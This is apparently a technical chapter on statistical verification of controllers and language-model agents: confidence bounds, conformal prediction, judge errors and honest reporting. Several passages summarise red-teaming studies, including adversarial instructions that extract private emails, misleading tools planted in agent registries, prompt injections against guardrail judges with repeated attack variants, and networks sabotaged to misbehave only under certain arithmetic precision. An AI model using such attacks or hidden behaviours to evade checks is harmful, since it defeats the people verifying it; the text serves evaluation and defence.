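With δ = 0.02 and 1,000 runs, k is 20. If the 20th-lowest robustness is 0.3 metres, the method predicts that the next run will keep a gap of at least 0.3 metres. Such predictions are correct at least 98% of the time, because a new run from the same distribution is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 runs, so it falls below the 20th calibration value with probability at most 20/1,001. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) describes this small finite-sample correction, which uses n + 1 instead of n.

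The argument requires only that the runs be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely; they need not be independent. Separate simulations with random starting states and disturbances are exchangeable, as *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) notes for a neural tracking controller. Successive moments of one run are not, so *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) reduces each simulated run of a power grid to a single score, taken from its worst moment.

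The 98% is an average over both the calibration runs and the new run, not a confidence bound on p. For nearly half of all possible sets of 1,000 calibration runs, more than 2% of future runs fall below the reported value, and for one set in twenty, more than about 2.8% do.

The difference matters for the braking requirement. The 20th-lowest robustness is positive whenever there are at most 19 collisions, and an engineer might then conclude that the controller meets the limit of 0.02. But a controller with p = 0.021 has at most 19 collisions in about 38% of batches. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound accepts at most 12 collisions, so it passes such a controller less than 5% of the time. The weaker guarantee needs fewer runs. The lowest robustness from 19 calibration runs gives a 95% prediction about the next run, while a lower bound on the fifth percentile with 95% confidence takes 59.

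Conformal prediction is better suited to predicting the outcome of a run in progress. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), a neural network predicted how a run would continue, and calibration runs determined a margin C for the error in the predicted robustness. The experiment used two controllers, one trained by imitation and one based on a control barrier function, which is a mathematical safety condition. In 100 test runs per controller, the predicted robustness exceeded the true value by at most C in 98 runs with the imitation controller and 92 with the other. A method with exactly 95% coverage would score 92 or lower in about 13% of such tests, so 92 does not indicate a fault.

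If a prediction is above C, the run should satisfy the formula. This rule held in 99 and 98 of the 100 runs. However, a run with a lower prediction cannot break the rule, so these figures partly reflect how often the method gave a warning.

### What a simulated result says about the vehicle

Every bound in this section applies to a simulator. Vin and colleagues state that their guarantees are sound for the simulated system, and they leave the gap between it and the real system to later work. Zarei and colleagues' results are further removed from the real robot, because they simplified its model so they could vary its starting position.

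Modest changes to a model can affect the result much more than sampling error does, as with the more slippery Racetrack road and the two conflicting estimates for the car-engine fuel controller. To measure this sensitivity, an engineer can repeat the analysis with several values of road grip, sensor delay and brake strength and report the highest bound, though this covers only the differences she thought of.

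To carry a bound over to the vehicle, she needs a limit on the difference between simulation and reality. Let η be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of runs, which statisticians call the total variation distance. Then

p(vehicle) ≤ p(simulator) + η.

The braking controller's bound is 0.0194 and its limit is 0.02, so η can be at most 0.0006. The simulator's errors can also accumulate because of the closed loop. If each of 100 steps may add the same error, each step must be accurate to within 0.000006.

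Conformal prediction can allow for a gap in the same way. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) assume that the real distribution is within a stated distance η of the calibration distribution, and widen the margin accordingly. If the distance is total variation, with δ = 0.05 and η = 0.02, the engineer would report the 30th-lowest of 1,000 robustness values instead of the 50th. The guarantee depends on the real distribution being within η of the calibration distribution, which simulation alone cannot establish.

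Even a well-calibrated simulator may stop matching the deployed system once its results are used. In the power grid study, the calibration runs used a controller without a safety margin. The deployed controller adds a margin computed from those runs, so its runs differ from the ones used to compute the margin.

Estimating η takes a lot of real data. With 100 real stops, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz band extends 0.136 above and below the measured distribution of stopping distances. That is enough to expose a badly wrong simulator but far too coarse to establish an η of 0.0006. If the engineer carries out 149 real test runs and none ends in a collision, they can conclude without a simulator that p is at most 0.02 under the test conditions.

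Real tests of components may be more practical. Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car by a given amount with probability at least 99%, and suggest that outside testing could establish this at 99.9% confidence. Doing so would require 688 brake tests without a failure, under conditions drawn from those the car will meet. The results would remain valid after the engineer retrains the network, as long as the brakes stay the same.

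## Estimating failure rates of language models and agents

Statistical model checking applies to a language model much as it does to the braking controller. A run can be a single response, a conversation, or an episode in which an agent (a language model that calls tools, such as databases or calendars) works on a task. A conversation is one run however many turns it has, because each reply depends on the earlier ones. The input distribution covers prompts or scenarios. A judge serves as the monitor and checks each transcript for violations of the property. Some judges search for fixed strings, while others are language models.

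### Randomness in the prompt and in the response

Let p(x) be the probability that a random response to the prompt x violates the property. The quantity an evaluation estimates depends on how the engineer draws prompts and responses. The last row uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so the same prompt always gets the same response.

| Design | What it estimates |
|---|---|
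| One fixed prompt, many sampled responses | p(x) for that prompt |
| A new random prompt for each run, one sampled response | The average of p(x) over the prompt distribution |
| A new random prompt for each run, greedy decoding | The share of prompts whose greedy response fails |

These numbers can differ widely. Suppose every prompt has p(x) = 0.1, but the greedy response is always harmless. Greedy evaluation then gives a failure rate of zero, while a chatbot that samples its responses gives a harmful one 10% of the time.

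### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing prompt distributions. A Lumos program represents prompts as a graph. In a test of conversations, for example, each node holds a question, and edges link questions with similar meanings. The program draws a random path of three nodes, sends the questions to the model in order, and records a success only if a judge rates all three replies safe. It repeats this with fresh random numbers and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of success, which researchers in this field call a certificate. The judge must keep no memory between runs and must not change during the evaluation. If a provider updates a hosted judge partway through, the second condition fails.

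Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about images of simulated roads. The simulator knows what is in each scene, so the judge only has to compare the reply with a known answer. When asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, Qwen2-VL was correct in about 83% of scenes in good weather and 6% in heavy rain (95% interval 3% to 10%). They describe the wrong answers as unsafe, but a wrong answer here means refusing a turn that the car could have made. A test of whether the car needed to stop is closer to a safety requirement. The other model, Llava, had an interval of 19% to 30% in good weather, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. They report 200 scenes per test, but one of their intervals, 50% to 62%, is too narrow for that number, which would give a width of about 14 percentage points.

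Chaudhary and colleagues also tested whether models would reveal private email addresses after random combinations of adversarial instructions. With one sampled reply per prompt, both models kept the address private with probability 0.94 to 0.99. A second analysis used a verifier that bounds the probability of a leak over every reply the model could generate to a given prompt. It put the probability of privacy at 0.52 to 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3. The sampled replies used the model's default decoding settings, which can make unlikely tokens rarer or exclude them, so the two analyses describe different systems. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude from the 0.76 figure, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 has at least a 24% chance of leaking. But 0.76 is an average of upper bounds from ten separate tests, and the 95% confidence applies only to each individual bound.

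Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, examine agents that pick tools from a public registry where anyone can publish. A retriever finds the ten entries that best match a request, and the agent selects one. Each run consists of ten rounds. Another language model adds five misleading tools to a pool of 300, observes the agent's choice, and replaces the five with new ones for the next round. The run succeeds only if the agent selects a suitable tool in every round.

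Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per test and computed one-sided 95% upper bounds on the probability of success. The bound was near 0.20, which corresponds to about 180 successes, for tools with labels such as "official" and for near-copies that pushed the right tool out of the ten retrieved. When they forced the retriever to include a suitable tool, the bound was still below 0.50, so retrieval did not explain all the failures. A trial succeeds only if the agent chooses well in all ten rounds, so an agent that chose well in 85% of rounds, independently, would succeed in only 20% of trials.

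An upper bound on success can show that an agent is weak, but evidence of safety requires a lower bound. If all 1,000 trials had succeeded, the upper bound would have been 1, which is true of any agent, and the lower bound would have been 0.997. Like the 0.20, that lower bound would apply only to the tested distribution. Because the misleading tools adapted to the agent's choices, the 0.20 does not estimate how often the agent succeeds in ordinary use.

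### Several responses to the same prompt

Evaluators often sample several responses to each prompt, because good prompts are harder to produce than responses. The responses are then not independent runs, just as many noisy copies of one image are not. Let m be the number of responses per prompt, and let ρ be the correlation between the verdicts on two responses to the same prompt. This correlation equals the share of a verdict's variance, p(1 − p), that comes from differences between prompts. The variance of the observed failure rate is

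1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as large as with independent runs. For ten responses to each of 100 prompts and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 responses carry the information of 1,000/5.5, or about 182, independent runs. Sampling more responses hardly helps. With 100 prompts and this correlation, the equivalent number can never exceed 200.

Suppose 12 of the 1,000 responses are harmful, and they come from three prompts with 7, 4 and 1 harmful responses. The estimated correlation is 0.49. An engineer who ignores it computes a one-sided upper bound of 0.0194. Using 182 runs instead of 1,000 to account for the correlation gives roughly 0.036, but this is an approximation without a guarantee. For a sound bound, she can treat each prompt as one run and count it as a failure if any of its ten responses is harmful. Three failures in 100 runs give an upper bound of 0.076. This also bounds p, because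 the probability that a single response is harmful is at most the probability that at least one of ten is.

One response to each of 1,000 different prompts would have given 1,000 independent runs for the same number of responses. Repeated responses to the same prompt are mainly useful for finding which prompts are dangerous.

### Errors made by the judge

Let s be the share of real violations that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. The judge then reports violations at the rate

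q = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

If p is 0.1%, and the judge misses nothing but has a false-alarm rate of 1%, then q is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Solving the equation for p gives the correction

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

The engineer has to estimate f and s from runs with known answers, and these estimates have errors of their own. If she estimates q from n runs, f from n₀ harmless ones and s from n₁ violations, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

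[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)².

Suppose the judge flags 110 of 10,000 responses as harmful, and also flags 10 of 1,000 responses that people have confirmed to be harmless. If the judge catches every harmful response, the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 0.001, with an approximate 95% margin of ±0.0066. About nine tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the judge's false positive rate, so judging more responses would barely narrow the margin. Reducing the standard error of the false positive rate to 0.0001 would take about a million confirmed harmless responses.

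A sound alternative is to put the upper Clopper-Pearson limit for q and the lower limit for f into the correction formula, allowing half of the permitted error for each. This gives an upper bound of 0.0085 on p. But it is usually easier to have people review the 110 flagged responses. If they confirm 10 as harmful, the upper bound on p is 0.0017 and does not depend on f.

Missed violations are more dangerous than false alarms because they make a system look safer than it is, and reviewing the flagged responses does not reveal what the judge missed. If the judge catches only 80% of violations, the bound rises from 0.0017 to 0.0017/0.8, or 0.0021. The engineer can estimate this share only from violations she found in some other way, and the judge may be worse at recognising the kinds that nobody has found.

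### Choosing a guardrail prompt

A guardrail is a judge that screens another model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it considers harmful. If the guardrail is a general-purpose language model, the engineer controls it mainly through its system prompt, the standing instructions that it receives with every request. In November 2026, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, used Clopper-Pearson bounds to choose this prompt:

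1. Generate 20 candidate prompts from training data.
2. Test each candidate on separate, labelled attacks and compute an upper bound on the share that it misses.
3. Keep the candidates whose bound is within the target.
4. Of these, choose the one that lets the most harmless requests through.

Like a search for bad schedulers, a search among 20 candidates needs a correction. Jawad and colleagues allow a total error probability of 10% and use the Bonferroni correction, so each candidate's bound may be wrong with probability 0.5%. The engineer can then choose among the candidates that pass by any criterion. The correction matters most with little data. Their smallest collection of prompt injections (texts that try to make a model ignore its instructions) had 149 attacks for the second step. To certify a miss rate of at most 10%, a candidate could miss only 5 of them, whereas a single candidate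 tested alone could miss 9. None of the 20 candidates passed with either of the two guardrail models tested.

A second procedure rewrites prompts in response to earlier results. Its candidates depend on the test data, so a correction for 20 fixed candidates no longer suffices. The procedure therefore limits how much information about the test data reaches the search. If a candidate's bound from the training data is more conservative than its bound from the test data, the search receives only the training bound. Otherwise it receives a rounded figure, which uses up part of an error budget, and the search ends when the budget runs out. The procedure found a certifiable prompt for all 12 combinations of guardrail model, injection dataset and target, compared with eight for the fixed list of 20.

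To check the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues repeated the second procedure on 50 random splits of one dataset, with targets of 20% and 30%. Whenever the procedure returned a prompt, the miss rate on held-out attacks was within the target. It averaged 9% for the 20% target and 15% for the 30% target. The bounds are evidently conservative, although the splits share many examples and so are not 50 independent tests.

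The certificate assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution and that the attacker tries each one only once. In a separate experiment, the attacker could try up to 100 variants of each attack. At least one variant got past a prompt from a standard optimiser for 80% of the attacks, compared with at most 7% for the prompt certified for a 10% miss rate. The experiment used only 30 attacks, so 7% is two attacks, and the one-sided upper confidence bound on that rate is about 20%.

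### Failures too rare to sample

A well-trained model may respond harmfully to a particular prompt x so rarely that sampling never finds a case. In July 2026, Nazeri and colleagues obtained positive lower bounds on p(x), the probability of a harmful response, by summing exact probabilities. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a partial response is the product of its token probabilities. Their algorithm repeatedly extends the partial response that looks most likely to become harmful. When the judge flags a partial response, the algorithm adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. For example, a flagged partial response with token probabilities 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5 adds 0.001. Unexplored branches could only increase the total, so it is a lower bound on p(x) with no sampling error, even if the search is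 badly guided.

The method needs the model's token probabilities. It also requires a property whose violation later text cannot undo, because the algorithm counts every continuation of a flagged opening as harmful. In most of the experiments, the judge only checked for listed terms, so it would also flag a refusal that mentioned one.

Nazeri and colleagues compared the two methods in 40 settings across four prompts, with a budget of 1,000 tokens each. Sampling always gave a lower bound of zero. The tree search gave a positive lower bound in 38 settings, but the largest was only 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The comparison put sampling at a disadvantage, since its upper bounds of 0.04 to 0.28 imply only 11 to 95 responses per setting. Still, at a failure rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, sampling would need more than two million responses to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. For the prompt with the largest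 lower bound, the two methods together put p(x) between about one in a million and one in ten. The positive lower bound proves that the model can produce a flagged response, but the range is too wide to give much information about how often it does.

### Exact checking of short outputs and small tasks

To calculate the whole probability, an exact checker builds a Markov chain whose states are partial texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible texts of five tokens, so the checker has to leave out unlikely tokens. The total probability of the texts this excludes is its truncation error.

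Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep the most likely tokens at each step until they cover a chosen share of the probability or reach a maximum number. They checked outputs of two to ten tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, they kept up to 15 tokens per step with a target share of 80%. The chain for five tokens had about 255,000 states and took 13 hours to build and check. It gave a probability of 3.65% that the continuation of a sentence about a player leaned towards male terms. That figure is exact for the truncated chain, but they report no error interval for the model. If every step kept exactly 80%, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability would remain after five tokens, and the model's true figure could be anywhere from 3.65% to about 70%.

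*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* adds an interval whose lower end is the calculated probability and whose upper end assumes that all the discarded probability would have satisfied the property. One of its two test systems is a small network that plans manufacturing steps. For the version trained on the most data, the average probability of a complete, well-formed plan was between 0.974 and 1. For the version trained on the least, it was between 0.128 and about 0.99. This interval is wide because that network spreads its probability over many unlikely outputs.

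For the best-trained network, the checker found no plan with its steps in the wrong order, but the 2.6% it discarded could consist entirely of such plans, so the violation rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2.6%. Sampling 114 plans and finding no violation would establish the same upper limit with 95% confidence.

Truncation is unnecessary if the model's choices are not random. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks language models that choose moves in small grid and trading games. The prompt describes the current state, and the random seed is fixed, so the model always makes the same move in the same state. Only the game is random, so the checker can calculate the exact failure probability over the states the model can reach.

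| System checked | Source of randomness | Largest chain (states) | Discarded probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models, 2 to 10 tokens | Token choice | 260,351 | Not reported |
| Manufacturing planner, 53-token vocabulary | Token choice | 2,208 | 2.6% on average with the most training data |
| Molecule generator, about 2,700-token vocabulary | Token choice | 37,397 | At least 1.8% on average |
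| Models playing small games | The game | 691 | None |

Even without truncation, one of the 15 game analyses timed out after five hours. In Frozen Lake, where the player must cross ice with holes in it, four of the five language models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained on the game. The fifth model, Mistral, had a probability of zero, but it could not reach the goal, because it could reach only four states and any path to the goal crosses at least seven cells.

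These results apply only to models whose next move depends on the current state alone. If an agent's choices also depend on its history, the chain needs a separate state for every history that affects them, and it quickly becomes too large. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan over a whole task.

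## Reading and reporting a statistical verification claim

The braking engineer observed 12 collisions in 1,000 runs, which gives a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound of 0.0194 on the collision probability p. The analysis is sound, but people can still misstate the result when they quote it. The usual mistakes are about what the 95% refers to, what a sequential test accepted, how many tests came before the one that passed, and which system produced the runs.

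### Two percentages in one sentence

A colleague might summarise the result as "the controller is 95% safe". The correct sentence is "with 95% confidence, at least 98.06% of runs end without a collision". The 98.06% describes the controller in its simulated circumstances, and the 95% describes the statistical procedure. The engineer can trade one for the other without a single new run:

| Confidence level | Upper bound on p | Collision-free runs, at least |
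|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0177 | 98.2% |
| 95% | 0.0194 | 98.1% |
| 99% | 0.0227 | 97.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.0268 | 97.3% |

Swapping the safety level and the confidence level changes the claim. Showing that a system is 99% safe with 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a failure, while showing that it is 95% safe with 99% confidence takes 90.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define a probability bound but describe it as a confidence level. Their "probabilistic" version of bounded model checking requires that a random run of at most k steps satisfy the property with probability at least 1 − δ, which they describe as a guarantee that the property "holds with confidence 1−δ across all traces". But the definition contains no confidence level, since δ is the largest share of runs that may violate the property. With δ = 0.05, an agent that screens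 10,000 bank customers could mishandle 500 of them and still meet the definition. An exact model checker calculates the probability and so needs no confidence level, but anyone who estimates it from runs needs a second number for the risk that the estimate is wrong.

The same paper proposes to approve an agent for deployment if it passes at least 95% of its test scenarios, with no confidence interval on the pass rate. Its pilot study used 30 scenarios per test suite. An agent that fails one of 30 would be approved with a pass rate of 96.7%, although the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is about 15%. If scenarios were independent draws, an agent with a 10% chance of failing each one would be approved 18% of the time.

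### Confidence belongs to the procedure

The engineer can say that she used a procedure whose upper bound falls below p in at most 5% of repetitions, and that this time the bound was 0.0194. This is different from saying that there is a 95% chance that p is at most 0.0194, because p is the same in every repetition and only the bound varies.

The difference can be large. Suppose a company tests 100 controllers, of which 95 have p just above 0.02 and five have p = 0.005. It accepts a controller if the upper bound is below 0.02, which allows at most 12 collisions in 1,000 runs. Each bad controller passes with probability 3.8%, so about 3.6 of them pass on average, along with the five good ones. The procedure's guarantee still holds, yet about 42% of the accepted controllers violate the requirement. To calculate the chance that an accepted controller is safe, the company has to know what share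 of the tested controllers were good. In a Bayesian analysis, the prior supplies this information.

Researchers routinely misinterpret confidence intervals. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) told 120 researchers and 476 students of psychology that a 95% confidence interval for a mean ran from 0.1 to 0.4, and asked which of six statements followed. None of them did, but 59% of the researchers agreed that the true mean had a 95% probability of being in that range, as did 58% of the first-year students, who had never taken a class in statistical inference. Only three researchers rejected all six statements, though this is a somewhat harsh standard because one statement used the phrase "we can be 95% confident", which also appears in some textbooks.

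Studies beyond that one survey support the finding. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed about a dozen studies of confidence intervals with more than 5,700 participants. They found similar difficulties among students, researchers and clinicians, and experience did not reliably help. Participants also commonly believed that 95% of future sample means would fall inside the first interval, but in simulations the figure is nearer 83%. So the estimate from a second batch of braking runs can fall outside the first interval without anything being wrong.

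There is some dispute over whether the popular reading is an error. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, argue that it confuses what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. Their simplest example estimates a mean from two observations. If the first is larger than the second, the procedure returns the whole number line, and otherwise it returns an empty interval. Half of all such intervals contain the mean, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. But anyone who has seen the interval knows whether it contains the mean, and would no longer give that a 50% chance.

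Miller and Ulrich objected that the popular statements are true under another everyday meaning of "probability". They treated the reported interval as one draw from a long series of intervals, 95% of which are correct. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) replied in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* that every interval belongs to many such series. For example, 95% of the usual intervals for a mean, computed from ten observations, contain the true mean. Among those in which the sample's standard deviation is 1.4 times the true one, 99.8% do. An interval in this second group belongs to both series, and the confidence level gives no reason to prefer one percentage to the other.

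Replication Index's *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation* (2018) objects more bluntly, doubting that a group of psychologists could have discovered a basic flaw in the interpretation of intervals after 80 years. This objection seems to misattribute the discovery. As Morey and colleagues document, Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, denied that a computed interval contains the true value with the stated probability. He meant the interval as a guide to action, in which one decides to behave as if the value lay inside because a policy of doing so is seldom wrong.

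Neyman's reading suits a regulator who approves many systems and wants to limit the share of bad ones that get through, but it is less satisfying for an engineer with a single car. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* calls the meaning of an interval "impossible to describe" once actual numbers have replaced the formula, though it grants that a p-value answers a fairly simple question. The engineer can therefore read a confidence bound as a summary of many such answers. For the braking controller, any p above 0.0194 would have produced 12 or fewer collisions less than 5% of the time. This statement is true, concerns the actual data, and needs no prior. Lytsy and colleagues report that some statisticians would accordingly rename these ranges "compatibility intervals".

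### What a sequential test accepted

Suppose the engineer had instead used Wald's sequential test, with an indifference region from 0.01 to 0.03 and error probabilities of 5%, and the test had accepted. She could report that a controller with p of 0.03 or more would have passed at most about 5% of the time. She could not report that "the test showed with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.02", because a controller with p between 0.02 and 0.03 breaks the requirement and may still pass with a probability well above 5%.

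A user can make a test finish sooner by widening the region. All the tests in the table have the same two error probabilities, and a user could describe any of them as a test of whether p is at most 0.02.

| Indifference region | Clean runs needed to accept | Chance of accepting a controller with p = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 291 | below 0.1% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 145 | 5% |
| 0.005 to 0.05 | 64 | 26% |
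| 0.001 to 0.1 | 29 | 46% |

With the widest region, acceptance takes only 29 clean runs, or half a minute at one run per second. It is then evidence only against controllers that crash in at least a tenth of their runs. A controller with p = 0.03 passes nearly half the time. Only the first row supports the claim the engineer wanted to make, because the upper endpoint of its region is the requirement.

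A report of a sequential test should state the indifference region in place of a margin of error, because "accepted at α = β = 0.05" on its own could describe any row of the table.

### Passing at the third attempt

The claim "The controller met the requirement at 95% confidence" can be true of the last test and still mislead. Suppose the engineer ran three batches of 1,000, saw 23, 19 and 12 collisions, and reported only the third. A fair report gives all three. The combined result is 54 collisions in 3,000 runs, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the collision probability is 0.0225, which is above the limit. Even that bound no longer has guaranteed 95% confidence, because the engineer used the results to decide when to stop.

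Every new batch gives a bad controller another chance to be lucky. If p is just above 0.02, a single batch passes with probability 0.038, so the chance that at least one of m batches passes is

1 − (1 − 0.038)ᵐ.

The last column of the table shows how strict each test must be to keep the total risk below 5%, using the Bonferroni correction.

| Attempts | Chance that a bad controller passes at least once | Collisions to allow per 1,000 runs |
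|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 12 |
| 5 | 17% | 9 |
| 10 | 32% | 9 |
| 20 | 54% | 8 |
| 100 | 98% | 6 |

The correction is smaller than one might expect. An engineer who allows herself up to ten attempts has to require at most nine collisions instead of twelve, and she has to fix the number of attempts before the first one.

The table applies equally to choosing among trained policies. Suppose she trains 20 networks from different random starting weights, tests each on 1,000 runs, and certifies the one with the fewest collisions. If all 20 have a p just above 0.02, the winner has 12 or fewer collisions in 54% of such searches. That result is therefore unremarkable for the best of 20 inadequate controllers, but a reader told only about the winner cannot know this. She can correct for the selection by testing the winner on fresh runs or by applying the limit of eight collisions to all 20.

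Engineers can easily select results without noticing. An engineer who shortens the time limit after a failed test has also made a second attempt, and so has one who discards three crashes as simulator glitches but keeps every safe run.

### Runs that repeat each other

A claim about "1,000 runs" assumes that the runs are independent. Several responses to the same prompt are not independent, and neither are runs that share random numbers.

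Suppose eight machines split 1,000 braking runs equally, and each seeds its random number generator from the clock. If all eight start in the same second, they all perform the same 125 runs. One collision among those 125 is then counted eight times, and the usual formula for eight collisions in 1,000 runs gives an upper bound of 0.0144, well within the limit. The real evidence is one collision in 125 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.0374.

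Picking seeds at random from a short range causes a milder version of the problem. A thousand seeds drawn from the numbers 0 to 9,999 include about 48 repeats. Using each run's number as its seed avoids repeats, provided the generator turns neighbouring seeds into unrelated sequences. The engineer can also compute a checksum of every trace and look for duplicates, but this misses runs that share only some of their random inputs, such as identical sensor noise on different roads. She needs to record each component's random inputs separately to catch those.

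### A different system from the one tested

The statement "The car hits the obstacle in at most 1.94% of emergency stops" omits all the conditions under which the engineer obtained the number. The bound holds for one version of the controller, in one simulator, with 10% of roads wet. With 30% of roads wet, the same controller had a collision probability of 2.6%. The simulator also differs from the real car, so the real collision probability may be different again.

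A set of test cases may not correspond to any distribution of use. Tuan and Sanyal generate at least two scenarios for each regulation an agent must follow, one that calls for applying the regulation and one that breaks it, and then remove duplicates. This is a sensible way to cover the regulations, but the pass rate weights a regulation that matters once a year as heavily as one that matters every hour, so it does not estimate how often the agent will make mistakes in actual use.

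The claim also stops applying after retraining, even if the new version scores better on average, as the extra training on the Racetrack map showed. Tuan and Sanyal handle this well by proposing a certificate whose cryptographic signature ties it to the agent's code, model version and rules version, so that a change to any of them voids it. The certificate also expires after a set time.

Two systems with identical weights can behave differently, because computers round the result of each arithmetic operation. A network's output therefore depends on the numerical precision and on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The differences are normally tiny, but in *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks to recognise handwritten digits that behaved normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. One network was right on 98.11% of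 test images in one precision and 0.11% in another. A second went from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when the number of images processed together rose from one to ten.

Szász and colleagues tested worst-case verifiers, which are supposed to prove that no small change to an image alters its label. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. The researchers conclude that none of the verifiers is sound for a network as deployed, because they analyse an idealised network with exact arithmetic.

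These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and an ordinary controller is unlikely to fail so badly, but the result still matters for sampling too. Statistical model checking runs the actual program, so it can cover the arithmetic, but only if the engineer tests the compiled controller on the type of chip used in the car. If she tested it on a data-centre processor instead, she could run both versions on the same seeds and bound how often their verdicts differ. The requirement allows a difference of only 0.0006. Showing that at a joint confidence of 90% would take about 5,000 pairs of runs without a disagreement, so it is easier to repeat the original 1,000 runs on the right chip.

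### A reporting checklist

The right-hand column fills in the list for the braking controller, with invented version numbers.

| What to report | Braking example |
|---|---|
| System: weights, software, precision, hardware | Controller 3.1, compiled for and run on the car's chip |
| Source and distribution of inputs | Simulator 2.0, one road in ten wet, listed ranges of speed and sensor noise |
| Rule for choices without probabilities | None needed, since the obstacle is stationary |
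| Property, time limit and monitor errors | G≤10 (d > 0); the monitor reads the true gap from the simulator |
| Runs, violations, discarded runs | 1,000, 12, none |
| Method, and when the number of runs was set | One-sided Clopper-Pearson; before the first run |
| Bound and confidence level, as two numbers | p at most 0.0194; 95% |
| Indifference region and error limits | Not applicable, since the test was not sequential |
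| Seeds and check for repeats | Run numbers 1 to 1,000; no duplicate traces |
| Other tests and rejected candidates | None |
| Changes that void the claim | New weights, chip, sensors or input distribution |

Much of this fits into one sentence: "In simulator 2.0, with one road in ten wet, controller 3.1 hits a stationary obstacle within ten seconds in at most 1.94% of runs, with 95% confidence (12 collisions in 1,000 independent runs, one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, number of runs fixed in advance)." The rest can go in an appendix.

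### Auditing a published claim

The abstract of the Lumos paper by Chaudhary and colleagues states that the vision-language model Qwen-VL produces "incorrect and unsafe responses with at least 90% probability" when asked about right turns in rain. The body gives enough detail to check this claim against the list.

Several items are in order. The body of the paper identifies the model as Qwen2-VL-7B with greedy decoding. A published program defines the distribution of scenes and draws a new scene for each run, so the runs are independent. The program also fixes the number of runs in advance, so the Clopper-Pearson method is sound.

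The width of one interval already cast doubt on the reported 200 scenes per test. The accuracy of 83.2% in clear weather does too, since with 200 scenes every accuracy is a multiple of 0.5%. A sample of 250 would fit, since 208 of 250 is exactly 83.2%, and it would also reproduce the published intervals for right turns. The sample size slightly affects the headline figure. The model was right in 6% of the rainy scenes, and the lower end of the two-sided interval for its error rate is just over 90% with 250 scenes and just under 90% with 200.

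The paper tests two models on three questions in two kinds of weather, and the abstract reports the worst of the 12 results. This selection matters little, because a Bonferroni correction for all 12 lowers the bound on the error rate only from 90% to about 88%.

The main weakness is the property being checked. The correct answer is always "yes", so the only possible mistake was to refuse a turn that the car could have made, and a program that said "yes" without looking at the image would score 100%. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the model in one such scene as more cautious than it needs to be, which is hard to reconcile with the word "unsafe" in the abstract.

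The scope is also narrower than the abstract suggests, because the model answered questions about single simulated images and did not drive. A more accurate headline claim would be: "In 94% of simulated scenes showing a clear road in heavy rain, Qwen2-VL-7B failed to say that a right turn was possible. With 95% confidence, allowing for 12 tests, the failure rate over this distribution of scenes is at least 87%."
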